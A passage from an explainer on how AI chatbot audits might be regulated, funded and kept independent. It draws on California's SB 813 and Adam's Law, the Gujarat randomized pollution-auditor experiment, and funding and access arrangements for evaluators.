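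Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill changed. An early version would have let private organisations certify AI products and given developers of certified products a defence against injury lawsuits. A later draft replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant in an injury lawsuit but doesn't settle it. If the invented app passed an audit and later failed a teenager, her family could still argue in court that the operator had been careless.

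A previous draft also defined a covered audit as a check of whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, effectiveness, reliability or security. The final definition refers instead to internal controls, processes and systems, which makes the audit closer to an accountant's report on a company's controls than to a product safety test.

Lawmakers made the last major amendments on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), or BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, described them in a letter the next day. The amendments removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and instructions to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. They also made clear that companies can offer AI in California without hiring a designated organisation or undergoing an audit, unless another law requires an audit.

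BSA welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill, arguing that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit. That objection weakened somewhat when Newsom signed Adam's Law two weeks later.

BSA's complaint about qualifications is more convincing. The law sets no minimum experience for designated organisations and doesn't require accreditation or independently validated methods. The agency could add such requirements, but if it doesn't, the state's designation could make a weak auditor look trustworthy. BSA also feared that California would diverge from international standards. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards only "to the extent practicable", which leaves the agency considerable freedom.

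BSA also warned that companies might feel forced to buy voluntary audits as protection against lawsuits. The final law doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to meet one of the standards, but a family's lawyer could still point out that the operator never had an audit. BSA would prefer companies to assess their own products' impacts and run risk management programmes. Those are useful, but an operator that overlooks indirect cries for help in its tests could easily overlook them in its impact assessment too.

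Fathom, which promotes independent verification organizations, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that licensed verifiers should compete for the business of AI companies that opt in. One body would set the standard, another would build the product and a third would test it. Participating companies would get a trusted signal and legal clarity. SB 813 provides much less legal clarity than its early drafts did, so companies now have less reason to opt in. Competition can also favor lenient verifiers over careful ones if companies prefer leniency.

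### What happened when factories couldn't choose their auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem with pollution audits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

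1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

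The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these factories. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

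The new system made such false passes about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution at factories in the new one than at factories that had chosen them, so the scheme hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. In 2015 Gujarat introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price.

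### Would it work for chatbots?

Conduct rules alone did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat while factories chose and paid their auditors. The state required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. It also limited how many factories a team could audit, made factories change auditors after three years and could ban auditors who cheated. AB 1405 relies on similar rules, and operators will still choose and pay their auditors, so the same problem could arise.

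But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so nobody can tell which mattered most. They argue that the changes support each other. Random assignment without re-checks, for instance, would leave room for bribes. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The results from Gujarat may not carry over to chatbots. Gujarat had numerical pollution limits, while Adam's Law sets no maximum for missed crisis referrals. Gujarat's regulator also punished factories, cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. More than 40 audit firms took part in the first year, but a state that randomly assigned auditors to chatbots might have only a handful to choose from.

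Re-checking, however, should transfer well. Suppose an auditor reports that the invented app missed the referral in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, or 1%. A second team repeats 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds 12 misses, or 6%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The app may have changed between tests, so the second team should start within days and the operator should disclose any updates.

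### Four ways to pay

Who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. Factories in Gujarat now pay for their audits but can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring them again the next year.

| Source of money | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Easy to arrange, and costs taxpayers nothing | It can replace a critical auditor if it also makes the choice |
| A levy on the industry | Breaks the direct link between auditor and client | Someone has to run the fund and decide who contributes |
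| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about harm that leads to claims |
| The state | Can audit companies that nobody else would pay to examine | Budgets and political priorities change |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies pay a levy of about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit. It estimates that each top company would pay about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who work with a single company.

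A single contribution of $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level of assurance. But a levy on capital spending wouldn't apply to the invented app's operator if it rents its model and owns no data centres. A consumer fund could instead charge operators according to their revenue or number of users, which would also help operators of small apps get audits they couldn't afford alone.

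Insurers have helped create testing industries before. Malackowski and Malackowski describe how an insurance investigator opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when faulty electrical equipment was burning down buildings. Brundage told Kahn that AI insurers could refuse to cover companies that hadn't been audited.

But insurers need reliable audits before they can price the risk. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), they have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will encourage audits only if the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. If the invented app missed a cry for help and the family never learned of the conversation, the insurer would pay nothing and have little reason to demand a better filter. Auditors need insurance too, since it is unclear who would be liable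 if an app passed an audit and then caused harm.

The state could pay for audits directly or only choose the auditors. Fathom considers OpenAI's proposal the weakest on this point among the federal proposals it compares, because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. California chose the same arrangement for Adam's Law.

Donations currently support some of this work, but they can also create conflicts of interest. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January, including gifts from staff at AI companies and from AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 certification. The risk is limited because AVERI doesn't conduct audits, but an auditor with the same donors would need to disclose them and perhaps refuse some of the money.

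### Working inside the company or outside it

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months or longer, with access similar to an employee's. For the invented app, they could read complaints as they arrived and trace a missed referral to its cause, which outsiders with test accounts can't do.

Access can make a big difference even when auditors aren't embedded in the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report. This access didn't stop METR from criticizing Anthropic's evidence. In its first review, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and concluded that the results showed little about the overall level of risk.

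But access can make evaluators dependent on the company. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on how researchers who rely on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. Embedded evaluators also spend every day with the people they assess, and may hope to work for the company later. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) puts assessments based on privileged access to a company at the low end of its scale of independence, although it says they can be thorough and leave records for others to examine.

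Contracts can reduce this dependence. METR says its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier projects. In its advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now calls on Congress to require similar assessments in which companies have no right to approve the final report. For the invented app, the contract should also prevent the operator from ending the evaluators' access over a finding it dislikes.

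Gujarat's re-checks suggest a way to combine the two. An embedded team could measure the invented app's referral rate from the logs, while a university or consumer group repeated some of the team's tests from ordinary accounts. A common fund could pay both, and the outside group should have no prospect of getting the embedded team's job. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the re-checks had a different class of licence from the auditors, so they could not have taken over the audits.
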